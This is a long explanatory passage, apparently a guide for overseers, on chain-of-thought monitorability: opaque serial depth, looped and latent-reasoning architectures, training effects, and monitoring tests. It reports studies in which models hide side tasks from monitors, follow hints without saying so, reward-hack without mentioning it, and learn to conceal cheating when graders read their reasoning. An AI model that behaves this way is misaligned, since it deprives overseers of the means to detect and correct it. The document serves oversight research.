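The exact rates need some caution because researchers who later reran the hint test on thirty models couldn't reproduce the R1 results. In their tests, R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Anthropic had found, and its disclosure rate depended heavily on which model judged the CoTs. But the basic effect persists. Newer Claude models still follow hints, though less often when the hint is wrong, and all thirty models were more likely to acknowledge a wrong hint than a right one. For many of the newest models, the judge could read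 only a summary of the CoT, so their rates aren't directly comparable with those of older models.

For an overseer, the main lesson of the hint tests is that an unwritten influence needs very little computation. Taking a hint is far easier than solving a competition problem, and a model with a horizon of only a few seconds could do it. A short horizon therefore doesn't guarantee that the CoT contains whatever changed the decision.

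### What a long horizon means for a task of many hours

A 30-minute horizon refers to how long a person works on the problem, not how long Astra thinks before answering. Astra may use a different method, including recall.

It also doesn't mean that Astra could do an eight-hour job as sixteen half-hour pieces without writing anything. Each piece usually depends on the result of the one before, so the model would still need text as working memory. Errors would also accumulate. If the model succeeded at each piece half the time, independently of the others, it would complete all sixteen about once in 65,000 attempts. Agents do much better than this because they run tests, notice failures and try again, and most of that leaves a readable record.

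OpenAI has some direct evidence on longer work. During software engineering work, it gave Astra side tasks that were maths problems Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to hide them from a monitor. Astra could solve them, but a full-context monitor always detected that it was working on them. This supports the claim that hard enough reasoning has to show up somewhere in the record. But the monitor was already looking for irrelevant maths, which is much easier to spot in a coding job than a bad reason for an ordinary coding decision.

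A longer horizon allows larger gaps between the written steps. In the billing job, a programmer might need 20 minutes to work out that the software rounds the total before it applies the discount. Astra could perhaps work that out in its activations and write only that the two steps should be swapped. The monitor would see the conclusion, the edit and the test results, but not which other fixes the model considered or why it rejected them. An eight-hour job could contain dozens of decisions of this size.

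Readers of *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that even four minutes of planning is enough to settle on a harmful course of action, and that a model can repeat such planning any number of times during a long task. Another thought that 15 minutes to an hour was too little for real long-term planning, provided that AI companies monitor competently, but found the trend extremely concerning. Much of the disagreement is about whether serious harm needs one long plan or only a series of short judgements. A plan that takes a person days to work out will probably leave traces in text, files or messages, but a short judgement, such as deciding that a folder of old code isn't worth searching, may leave none.

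An overseer can use the horizon to interpret a CoT that seems incomplete. If the decision would take a person five minutes, Astra may have made it in its activations, and the overseer should check the decision itself, for example by searching the folder. If it would take a person two days, Astra almost certainly didn't make it without writing anything, so the missing work is more likely to be in another row of the component map, such as a script, a notes file or a subagent.

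## Calculate how much hidden computation the architecture allows

A model's opaque serial depth is the number of steps, each depending on the one before, that it can take before it has to write something people can read. An overseer can calculate this from the model's design, whereas measuring a time horizon requires testing a finished model. The calculation uses no test questions, so memorised problems and badly worded prompts can't distort it, and a developer can do it before training the model.

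In March 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind published the exact definition in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They wanted to make precise the claim that a Transformer can't do long chains of reasoning without writing some of the reasoning down.

### Why more text doesn't mean more depth

A standard Transformer with 50 layers that has written 10,000 tokens can use attention to look back at all of them. But information only moves up through the layers, so each step from an earlier token to a later one also goes up at least one layer. A chain of hidden computation therefore reaches the top after at most 50 layers, and it can continue only through a written token.

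Counting layers gives a reasonable first estimate, but one model's layer may do much more than another's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use circuit depth, a measure from the theory of computation. If the model were rebuilt from very simple parts, each doing one small operation such as adding two numbers, its circuit depth would be the number of parts on the longest path from input to output. Parts that work side by side don't lengthen the path, so the measure separates serial work from parallel work. This difference matters because, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits of reasonable size can't solve some planning problems that a longer calculation can.

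Adding eight numbers takes three steps, because a circuit can add them in four pairs, then add the four sums in two pairs, then add the last two. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. Here is the count for a tiny network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes 2 steps.
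- The second layer multiplies, adds four products and applies the function, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.
- The output multiplies and adds four products, which takes 1 + 2 = 3 steps.

The depth is 9. For a language model, the researchers mark certain points as readable, normally the tokens, and measure the depth between them:

opaque serial depth = the largest value, over all readable points, of the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes that point from earlier readable points

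The circuit must also be a reasonable size. Otherwise, an enormous table of every possible input and its answer would count as a shallow circuit.

### The Gemma figures

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, but the depth of any circuit that does the same job is an upper bound on the minimum. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated such bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of Google models whose weights anyone can download, at each model's maximum context length.

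| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length has even less effect. For the 1B model the bound is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds eight steps. Those steps come from attention, which adds up contributions from more positions.

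Counting by hand takes hours, so the researchers also released a program that does it in seconds and gives bounds about 28% higher than hand counts. They ran it on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. This one used 11 billion of its 91 billion parameters per token. The program gave it a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers concluded that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth than ordinary ones.

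That makes sense, because experts run in parallel. But the test model also had only 28 layers, compared with Gemma's 48. Scaling Gemma's figure down to 28 layers gives about 6,600, so the layer count alone could account for roughly two thirds of the gap. An overseer shouldn't assume that a model is shallow because it uses experts.

### Redwood's stricter version

The answer depends heavily on which points count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that partly to judgement. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a fixed rule on its blog in September 2026 and followed it with a paper in November. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, call their version NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. A point in the computation interrupts the hidden chain only if it meets these conditions:

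- Pretraining taught the model to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- The model can output only tokens that got their meaning from that pretraining, apart from a few markers with a set meaning, such as the end of a text.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as some other kind of data.

They also require that training not pass correction signals backwards through the point, from later computation to earlier, which mostly follows from the other conditions. Such signals would adjust the contents to suit the next layer, whether or not a reader could still understand them.

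Redwood also allows more powerful parts in the circuit. Each can be any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one, and a circuit can have up to 10²⁶ of them. In Gemma 3 1B, 22 layers attend only to the latest 512 tokens and need 73 steps each. The other four attend to the whole context and need 79 each. Choosing the output token takes another 32:

22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

This is less than half the depth of 4,490 that Google DeepMind gives for the same model. Redwood's circuit is shallower because it packs two 16-bit numbers into one 32-bit number, merges successive operations and does more in parallel. Depths are therefore comparable only if they were calculated with the same method.

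For a standard Transformer there is a shortcut:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of the list of numbers passed between layers, and S is the number of tokens in the context. Each logarithm is rounded up. For Gemma 3 1B, this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed count.

Across open-weight models, Sheffield and colleagues found that depth closely follows layer count and has grown with roughly the fourth root of the parameters used per token, so doubling depth would take 16 times as many of those parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to grow about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000. Developers have obtained longer reasoning mainly by having models write more text, which people can read.

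Two recent models sit well above the trend. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a small balancing calculation many times, which adds about 12,200 steps over its 61 layers. But each calculation handles only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned, so these steps can't carry out reasoning, and Redwood treats the high figure as a flaw in the measure. Kimi-K3's figure is harder to dismiss because some of its layers carry a running state from token to token. A circuit can compute that state largely in parallel, so the depth rises only moderately instead of in step with the length of the text, but Redwood still finds the increase somewhat concerning.

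An agent that keeps its notes, summaries and messages in text has the same NLS depth over a whole job as in a single forward pass. This is true of the billing agent, because its notes file, context summary and subagent reply are all ordinary text. Its script doesn't count toward the depth, because Redwood treats tools as outside the AI system. So in the component map, depth describes only the activations.

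### How each design changes the count

The effect of a new design is easiest to see by counting layers. The table uses the same 50-layer model and assumes 1,000 hidden steps in designs where they replace written ones.

| Design | What passes on without readable text | Longest hidden chain, in layers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | Nothing beyond one pass | 50 |
| Looped 4 times | Activations, between loops on one token | 200 |
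| Coconut, 1,000 steps | Top-layer activations, in place of tokens | 50,000 |
| Invented tokens, 1,000 steps | Symbols with no human meaning | 50,000 |
| Mixed token embeddings, 1,000 steps | Blends of several tokens | 50 or 50,000, depending on the rule |
| Full-bandwidth Transformer, 10,000 positions | Top-layer activations, alongside tokens | Up to 500,000 |

**Looped layers.** In an article on Astra, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka gives two examples of looped models that anyone can download. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44 layers, and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for 192. The chain of hidden computation still ends when the model writes a token, so writing a longer text doesn't extend it.

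In some models, the operator can also set the number of loops. One research model has only eight distinct layers, but its middle four can repeat any number of times, and at 64 loops the model applies 260 layers per token. An overseer therefore needs to know the loop count in use. In a riskier variant, different loops share the stored results that attention reads. The first loop on a new token can then read what the last loop produced on an earlier one, so the hidden chain grows with the text.

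Coconut, a design from Meta, replaces the written chain of thought (CoT) with hidden states. Instead of choosing a token, the model feeds the activations from its top layer into its first layer as the next input. Each step adds another full pass through the layers to the hidden computation. A CoT monitor has nothing to read until the model returns to ordinary text.

**Full-bandwidth Transformers.** The model in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) still writes a token at each step, but it combines that token with the top-layer activations from the previous step and feeds both back in. A result can therefore pass from the first position to the last without appearing in the text, while the monitor receives what looks like a normal CoT.

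The full-bandwidth design doesn't increase the total number of serial steps, since an ordinary 50-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens also works through 500,000 layers one after another. But in the ordinary model, this chain of computation must pass through a single token every 50 layers. With Gemma's vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, that token carries at most 18 bits of information, while the activations contain thousands of numbers. The full-bandwidth design adds a second path around the token that can carry much more information.

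**Invented tokens.** Developers can also add new tokens to a model's vocabulary and train the model to reason with them, without tying them to any human language. The log then contains discrete symbols that form as narrow a channel as words do, but nobody knows what they mean. Redwood counts the whole sequence as hidden.

**Mixed token embeddings.** Software normally turns the chosen token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and feeds that to the model. Some designs instead feed in a weighted average of several candidates' embeddings, such as 60% "before" and 40% "after". Brown-Cohen and colleagues would still count this as readable, because the ingredients are ordinary tokens and the training hasn't changed. They also cite an experiment in which only a few of the possible lines of reasoning mattered. Sheffield and colleagues count it as hidden, because the model never saw such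 blends in pretraining and they have no clear equivalent in language. The same system could have a depth of 50 or 50,000 depending on the rule, so anyone quoting a depth needs to say which rule they used.

If the billing agent's harness saved activations as memory instead of a notes file, a chain of hidden reasoning could also continue from one job to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the model's size and context length would then no longer limit the chain's depth.

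### The dispute over Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the company had built it using "recurrent depth", another name for looping. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes the alarm among AI safety researchers, who use "neuralese" to mean reasoning that a model does in a form people can't read. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Redwood's paper, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Some researchers thought that no company should trade away any monitorability for performance, because the first such trade makes the next one easier.

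Pachocki replied that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He didn't deny that Astra uses loops. Raschka thinks it probably does, but notes that OpenAI hadn't confirmed this and that a model with more ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability.

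If the figure is right, it rules out the worst fears about Astra. If GPT-4 were the 50-layer model in the table, Astra could have at most 100 layers, far below 500,000. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and Astra's more recent predecessors may have been shallower. If GPT-4 had a depth of 100 and the model before Astra had 70, a depth of 200 for Astra would be nearly three times its immediate predecessor's. Sheffield and colleagues think an increase of two or three times is possible. At the rate they project for standard Transformers, even a doubling would normally take years.

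Everyone agrees that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, but they disagree about how much of the difference comes from its design. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI and the lead author of the position paper, attributes the decline to greater intelligence rather than to architecture changes. Pachocki agrees, and one cause he lists is that AI is getting better at reasoning about and manipulating its own reasoning.

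Raschka also doubts that loops are a major cause. More capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they write less whatever their design. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and he doesn't think anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for that reason.

Sheffield and colleagues say that the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. The large rise in Astra's no-CoT time horizon fits that explanation, but it also fits OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI also changed the mix of Astra's pretraining data and how it graded the model during reinforcement learning.

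The two explanations overlap more than the argument suggests. Loops let a model do more computation before it writes anything, which is one way for it to become "smarter" without a CoT. To separate the effects, a developer could train two versions on the same data, one with loops and one without, and compare their monitorability at equal accuracy. Comparing Astra with Sol can't separate them because too much else changed. The result would matter for oversight planning. A developer can remove loops from the next model, but if the decline comes from general ability, every better model will be harder to monitor, including those with a standard design.

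### Will latent reasoning take over?

The experts in UK AISI's survey disagreed on whether latent reasoning, which a model carries from step to step in activations, will replace reasoning in text. Much depends on whether it makes models cheaper or better, and research from the second half of 2026 offers some evidence for each side.

Wang and colleagues trained full-bandwidth models with a billion parameters. These matched or came close to standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and the feedback added less than 1% to the computation of a forward pass at each generation step. Developers can also add the feedback late in the training of an ordinary model, so they don't have to start over to switch. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), a design from November, passes on outputs from inside the layers as well as the top-layer state.

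The most careful test of whether feedback is worth the extra compute is less favourable. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without feedback at sizes up to 778 million parameters. At a fixed size, feedback saved up to 48% of the training compute needed to reach the same accuracy at predicting text. But feedback takes about 1.2 times as much compute per training token. When the researchers used their fitted formula to estimate the effect of spending that extra compute on a standard Transformer about 1.2 times larger, the standard model came out slightly ahead every time. The feedback model's remaining advantage is that it is smaller and so cheaper to run, which matters most to a company serving many users.

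Looping also brings modest gains. Raschka describes a September study of models with up to 54 billion parameters, which estimated that running the middle layers twice saves about 7% to 18% of training compute. Nanbeige's developers found that a third loop helped only a little and made training slower and less stable.

These results suggest that commercial models are likely to use a few loops, but a complete move to latent reasoning is much less certain. However, none of the experiments comes near the scale of a frontier model, and the savings Huang and colleagues measured grew with the amount of training data. Companies may also hold back for safety reasons. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent designs so that people can still read models' reasoning, and Redwood wants developers to track and report depth.

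An overseer can ask a system's supplier how many times each layer runs per token, and whether anything other than readable tokens passes from one step to the next. The second question matters more, because passing anything else can multiply the depth of hidden computation by the length of the text.

### What a depth figure leaves out

A published depth is an upper bound on the serial steps a design allows, but the model may not have learned to use them. A full-bandwidth model with a limit of 500,000 steps might pass very little information through its hidden path, and finding out would take experiments on its activations.

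A low depth figure is no guarantee either, because depth doesn't measure parallel work. A wider model can consider more possibilities at once with almost no extra depth, and filler tokens help a model in the same way. Redwood describes a more extreme case in which many deeply recurrent models start exchanging activations instead of text. Their depth might hardly change, but the amount of unreadable computation would multiply. Sheffield and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, the total computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text.

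NLS depth also doesn't account for ordinary post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a product. Redwood designed it this way so that developers could calculate it in advance. A model's depth stays the same if reinforcement learning makes its CoT garbled or much shorter, or if developers train it to do several formerly written steps in a single pass. If the billing agent's supplier did the latter, the agent might stop writing out how it compared the two orders of rounding and discounting, and the monitor could no longer read that comparison.

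## Check how training changes what gets written

A model's architecture limits how much hidden computation it can do, but training determines how much it does and what it writes down. Developers usually train for cheaper answers or higher scores, and the CoT changes as a side effect.

In its November 2026 study of the model lifecycle, OpenAI looked for these side effects in pretraining (where a model learns to predict large amounts of text), architecture, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data. It tracked two proxies for monitorability. One is no-CoT ability, measured by time horizons. The other is CoT controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its CoT should look like, such as a ban on a word that the problem naturally calls for.

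If a model can shape its CoT when told to, training may more easily produce CoTs that look right whatever the model is computing. The CoT of a model that can't do this probably follows its computation fairly closely. In March 2026, OpenAI tested whether 13 reasoning models could follow instructions about their CoTs, and the share of CoTs that complied ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noted in the CoT that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it.

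The lifecycle study found that better text prediction and some architectural changes improve no-CoT ability, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability. These trends support OpenAI's prediction that monitoring will get harder, but OpenAI warns that the two measures are imperfect proxies. Both measure ability, so a model that started habitually writing less could still score the same as before.

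These tests are also useful only if developers run them. Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control over its CoT than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

### Better prediction, less need to write

Developers judge a base model, which has been through pretraining only, partly by its perplexity. This measures how uncertain the model is about the next token in a text:

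perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it gave three tokens in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had split its probability evenly among four tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Much human writing gives answers without showing the steps. A textbook's answer key may print only "391" for an exercise many pages earlier that asked for 17 × 23. To predict those digits well, a model has to do the multiplication in its activations. This is probably one reason pretraining improves a model's ability to solve problems without a chain of thought, even though nobody aims for that.

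In the December 2026 forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collected evidence that a base model's perplexity strongly correlates with the finished model's no-CoT ability, and argued that lower perplexity consistently leads to more of that ability. The correlation alone can't establish that lower perplexity is the cause, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and have more layers. But overseers can still use perplexity as an early warning, since developers can measure it before post-training begins. draganover wants all frontier developers to publish how their models' perplexity relates to no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done.

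OpenAI has also proposed pacing AI development by capping perplexity. If perplexity does drive no-CoT ability, a cap would slow the growth of that ability too. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate how much a cap would slow overall progress. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a general capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. A cap might therefore slow progress by about half, with a 95% interval from a quarter to almost two thirds.

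Ivanov isn't sure that the estimate carries over to closed models, and developers might game a cap. If a developer blocked a model from ever writing a Z, its perplexity would become infinite, because it would give zero probability to tokens that do occur in real text, yet it could remain just as capable. A cap would also push developers towards post-training, where reinforcement learning can raise the other proxy, controllability.

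### What a length penalty removes

Every token costs money to generate, so developers have a reason to reward short CoTs. The steps a model can leave out without losing accuracy are mostly those it can do in its activations. A length penalty therefore trains the model to stop writing those steps down. The billing agent, for example, would earn a higher reward for writing only "swap the steps" than for also explaining why.

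In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured how training affects the chain of thought (CoT) of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. They trained it for 200 steps with a length penalty tied to correct answers. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then gave each CoT two ratings from 0 to 4, one for whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer (completeness) and one for whether an unaided person could understand it (legibility). The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings, so a CoT rated 4 for completeness and 1 for legibility scores 2.

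| Questions | Before the penalty | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

These drops are modest, and the scores are one model's ratings of the text, not a measure of how much a monitor catches. But the scores were still falling when training stopped. They also fell on maths and general knowledge, although the researchers applied the penalty only to science questions.

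### How a reward on outputs reaches the CoT

A developer can leave the CoT ungraded and still change it. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, and the training software compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Suppose two attempts out of eight score 1 and the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the others have an advantage of −0.25. The update makes every token in the successful attempts more likely, including the CoT tokens, whether or not they contributed to the success.

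The effect can also spread through the weights, and researchers call this spillover. The same weights produce both the CoT and the output, so training a model to sound confident in its answers may make its CoTs sound more confident too.

A flawed reward makes this worse, because the model learns to do something that its instructions never mention. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained pairs of models from the same starting point. One model in each pair received a reward that matched the instructions, and the other received a flawed one. Both rewards depended only on the output. There were three tasks:

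- **Length.** The instructions set a word limit, but the flawed reward paid for exceeding it.
- **Judging.** The model had to score two responses that people liked equally. The flawed reward favoured whichever came from a Gemini model over one from a Claude model.
- **Coding.** The model had to write a correct program, but the flawed reward paid only for programs that passed some tests and failed others.

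Models trained with the flawed reward learned to do what it rewarded in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for the control models. GPT-5.6 Luna, used as a CoT monitor, flagged only 18% of these cases, and the average g-mean² was 0.13. On the length task, some answers reached three times the limit even though the CoT was mainly about staying within it. On the coding task, the CoTs in some training runs shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

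Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with Luna, a much stronger monitor, raised the average score by only 0.09. It didn't help at all on the judging task, where the CoTs rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. Yan and Hewitt also repeated the length task without stating a limit in the prompt, and the average score stayed about as low, so the problem can arise without a direct conflict between instructions and reward.

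The experiment shows that a model can learn a behaviour from its reward without describing it. It is weaker evidence that training removes reasoning that used to be readable, although that did happen in the coding runs where the CoT collapsed. None of the three behaviours requires much planning, and a monitor could catch every overlong answer by counting the words in the output.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* makes the more optimistic case that monitorability improves spontaneously during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a check that a maths answer is right. Both findings can hold. If the reward checks what the instructions ask for, reasoning about the task is also reasoning about how to score well. The trouble in Yan and Hewitt's experiment began when the reward and the instructions differed. Yan and Hewitt argue that such mismatches are hard to avoid in practice,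 because nobody can check every result perfectly in a complex environment.

### When a grader reads the CoT

A grader that sees the CoT also rewards how it looks. If the grader marks down attempts whose CoT mentions a shortcut, the model can improve its score either by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it. Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that training against a CoT monitor can lead a model to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

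Cheng quotes the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, in which Google describes a small training run, separate from any production model, where the grader could see the CoT. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of reward hacking cases in which the model didn't mention the hacking rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. When Google hid the CoT from the grader in a comparable run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The comparison makes it likely that showing the grader the CoT caused the drop in mentions, though this is only one pair of small runs.

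Developers have done the same thing by accident. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some models that graded its reinforcement learning had been able to read the CoT. It found this after building a system to detect such exposure and running it on past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes OpenAI's evidence in detail. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

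OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably did little harm to monitorability. Seeing the CoT had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got the same monitorability score, but it didn't do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it graded CoTs on purpose and found that various amounts of this training didn't change the properties it was studying. All but one of those experiments exposed more attempts to grading than the accident had in any released model.

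Redwood mostly agreed. Its reviewer judged that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that news of the accident would otherwise have caused. The other 20% is concern about effects too small or too rare for OpenAI's tests to detect. Two graders that couldn't see the CoT but had slightly different prompts might disagree 3% of the time, so a comparison between graders could miss a 1% effect from seeing it. The reviewer guessed that the training run may have involved ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of them went through the affected grader and the CoT changed 1% of its verdicts, that would be 1.5 billion tokens of training pressure, more than most published experiments on the subject use in total.

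The reviewer's main example is a model that mentions a worrying goal in one affected attempt out of a thousand and gets a lower score whenever it does. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its CoT or its monitorability score. The reviewer put the chance that the accident suppressed something like this at about 3%. A monitor would probably still catch such a model doing damage, but the developer would have lost an early sign that something was wrong with the model's goals. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought this scenario was unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

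Anthropic has had the same problem on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the company exposed the CoT of Claude Mythos Preview to graders in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least its second independent incident. The percentages alone don't show which company's models were affected more, because that also depends on how much the CoT changed the grades.

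### Text that works for the model but reads badly

A CoT can lead to a good output even if it is unclear to people. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, became known for odd repeated phrases in its CoT, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions". Researchers still disagree about where they came from. Examples from before o3's safety training look less garbled, which suggests that the safety training caused much of the repetition. But even the earlier examples contain words that the model used with new meanings.

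One way to test whether others would interpret a CoT as the model that wrote it does is to give it to a different model. Yan and Hewitt gave CoTs from their misbehaving models to the original model, which had never received the flawed reward, and had it write the output. On the length task, the original model exceeded the word limit nearly as often when the CoT never mentioned exceeding it as when the CoT mentioned it explicitly. The CoTs that didn't mention it tended to list many topics to cover, and covering them all makes an answer long.

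The model relied on those lists, which were in plain English, and the monitor still missed most of the violations. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that cleaning up the language will make the reasoning monitorable again. Selecting tidy CoTs for further training also rewards appearance, as a grader would.

The same risk arises when developers train new models on the output of older ones. The Redwood reviewer worries that a new model could inherit an unreliable style of CoT this way, and that flaws in the older model's text may be very hard to find afterwards. A reader of the review added that even good CoTs could cause trouble by teaching the new model that its reasoning should look nice. The reviewer thinks that this inheritance and spillover together may well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. Keeping graders away from the CoT may not be enough.

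### What a developer can do at each stage

**During reinforcement learning,** a developer can hide the CoT from every grader and scan the training logs for leaks. The Gemini comparison is the best evidence for this. The software is fairly cheap, but the developer loses a useful signal, because graders can't penalise a plan to hack that appears only in the CoT. People can still read the CoTs to find which test the model is exploiting and repair that test.

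When nobody knows what is wrong with a reward, Yan and Hewitt suggest working it out from the training run. They show a language model a selection of outputs and their rewards, and ask it to describe what the reward favours. They then retrain from the start with that description in half of the prompts, but update the model as if the prompts had not included it, so that the model learns to mention the real objective unprompted. This raised the monitor's detection rate from 18% to 85%. The method requires a second training run and produces more false alarms, some of them on models with a sound reward. The new models still misbehaved 79% of the time. For most developers, the description itself is probably the more useful result. For example, a developer who reads "A high reward is predicted by the response exceeding the 1,351-word limit" can correct the reward.

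**Separating the writers** would address spillover more directly. One model would write the CoT and another would turn it into an output, so training the second to give polished answers couldn't alter the first. The developer would have to train and run two models, and the second could still do some reasoning of its own in its activations. Anwar and colleagues use a partial separation that needs only one model, applying one training signal only to the CoT tokens and another only to the output tokens. Both signals still change the same weights, so this can reduce spillover but can't rule it out.

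**After the main training,** a developer can try to repair the CoT. Anwar and colleagues have the model attempt each task several times and reward each CoT for how well it predicts its own output:

score = ln(probability of the output after its own CoT) − ln(average probability of that output after each CoT in the group)

They divide this by the length of the output. If an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own CoT and 0.2 on average, the score before that division is ln 4, or about 1.4. The score is zero if all the CoTs predict the output equally well, because reading one of them wouldn't help a monitor predict the output. A model could raise its score by developing a private code that links its CoTs to its outputs, so a second term penalises changes in which outputs follow a given CoT. The method uses no monitor, so the model can't learn to satisfy a particular one.

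On the science questions, this recovered 56% of the monitorability lost to the length penalty and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% and kept 73%. The researchers also tried it on a small coding model that had learned to hide its cheating during earlier training against a monitor. The monitor's detection rate rose from 1.4% to 37%, with false alarms on about 4% of honest programs. The model also cheated in 27% of cases instead of 86%, though the monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained.

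Any model trained for monitorability needs to be checked by monitors that weren't used in its training. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) compares three such training methods and evaluates every model with three separate monitors, none of which was the judge during that model's reinforcement learning.

**Throughout training,** a developer can run the same tests on each checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through. Guan and colleagues released most of their monitorability datasets and their scoring code in April 2026, so the main requirement is computing time. Averages can hide a growing number of very poor CoTs, so it helps to also record the worst of several CoTs for each question, as Anwar and colleagues do.

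Detecting rare statements takes much larger samples. If a model still mentions something in one CoT out of a thousand, a developer has to read about 3,000 CoTs to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. Those CoTs also need to come from the kinds of task where the statement used to appear. An automated search can cover that many, but only if someone has decided what to look for.

A company that buys its model from a supplier has no checkpoints, but it can compare versions. The billing company could keep a few hundred old bug reports and rerun them whenever the supplier updates the model. For the bugs that both versions fixed correctly, it would count how many of each version's CoTs give a reason for the chosen fix. If the count falls, the new version is leaving out reasoning that the monitor used to read.

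## Read the activations where text no longer shows the reasoning

A monitor that reads activations can detect reasoning that the model never wrote down. But these methods are newer than text monitoring and need access to the model's internals, so an overseer should first find out how much a text monitor still catches when more of the reasoning happens in activations.

### What text monitors lose when a model loops more

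The looped Ouro models suit this question because a researcher can change how many times a model runs its layers without retraining it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tests two of them, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, at the default four loops and at six and eight. At eight loops, the larger model applies 384 layers to each token.

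The researchers used eight sets of questions. In five of them, the prompt included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it included a fact or preference that the model was supposed to use, such as extra evidence in a legal case. Another model then read each CoT and judged whether it showed reliance on this cue. The score compares how often the monitor noticed the cue's influence with how often the cue made the difference:

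monitorability score = share of correct answers flagged / share of correct answers due to the cue, up to 100%

For example, if the user's guess accounts for two thirds of a model's correct answers, a monitor that flags half of all the correct answers scores 75%. Unlike g-mean², this score doesn't fall when a monitor raises false alarms.

As a stress test, the researchers also told the models to keep the cue out of their reasoning. Three of the tasks that supplied the answer showed a decline:

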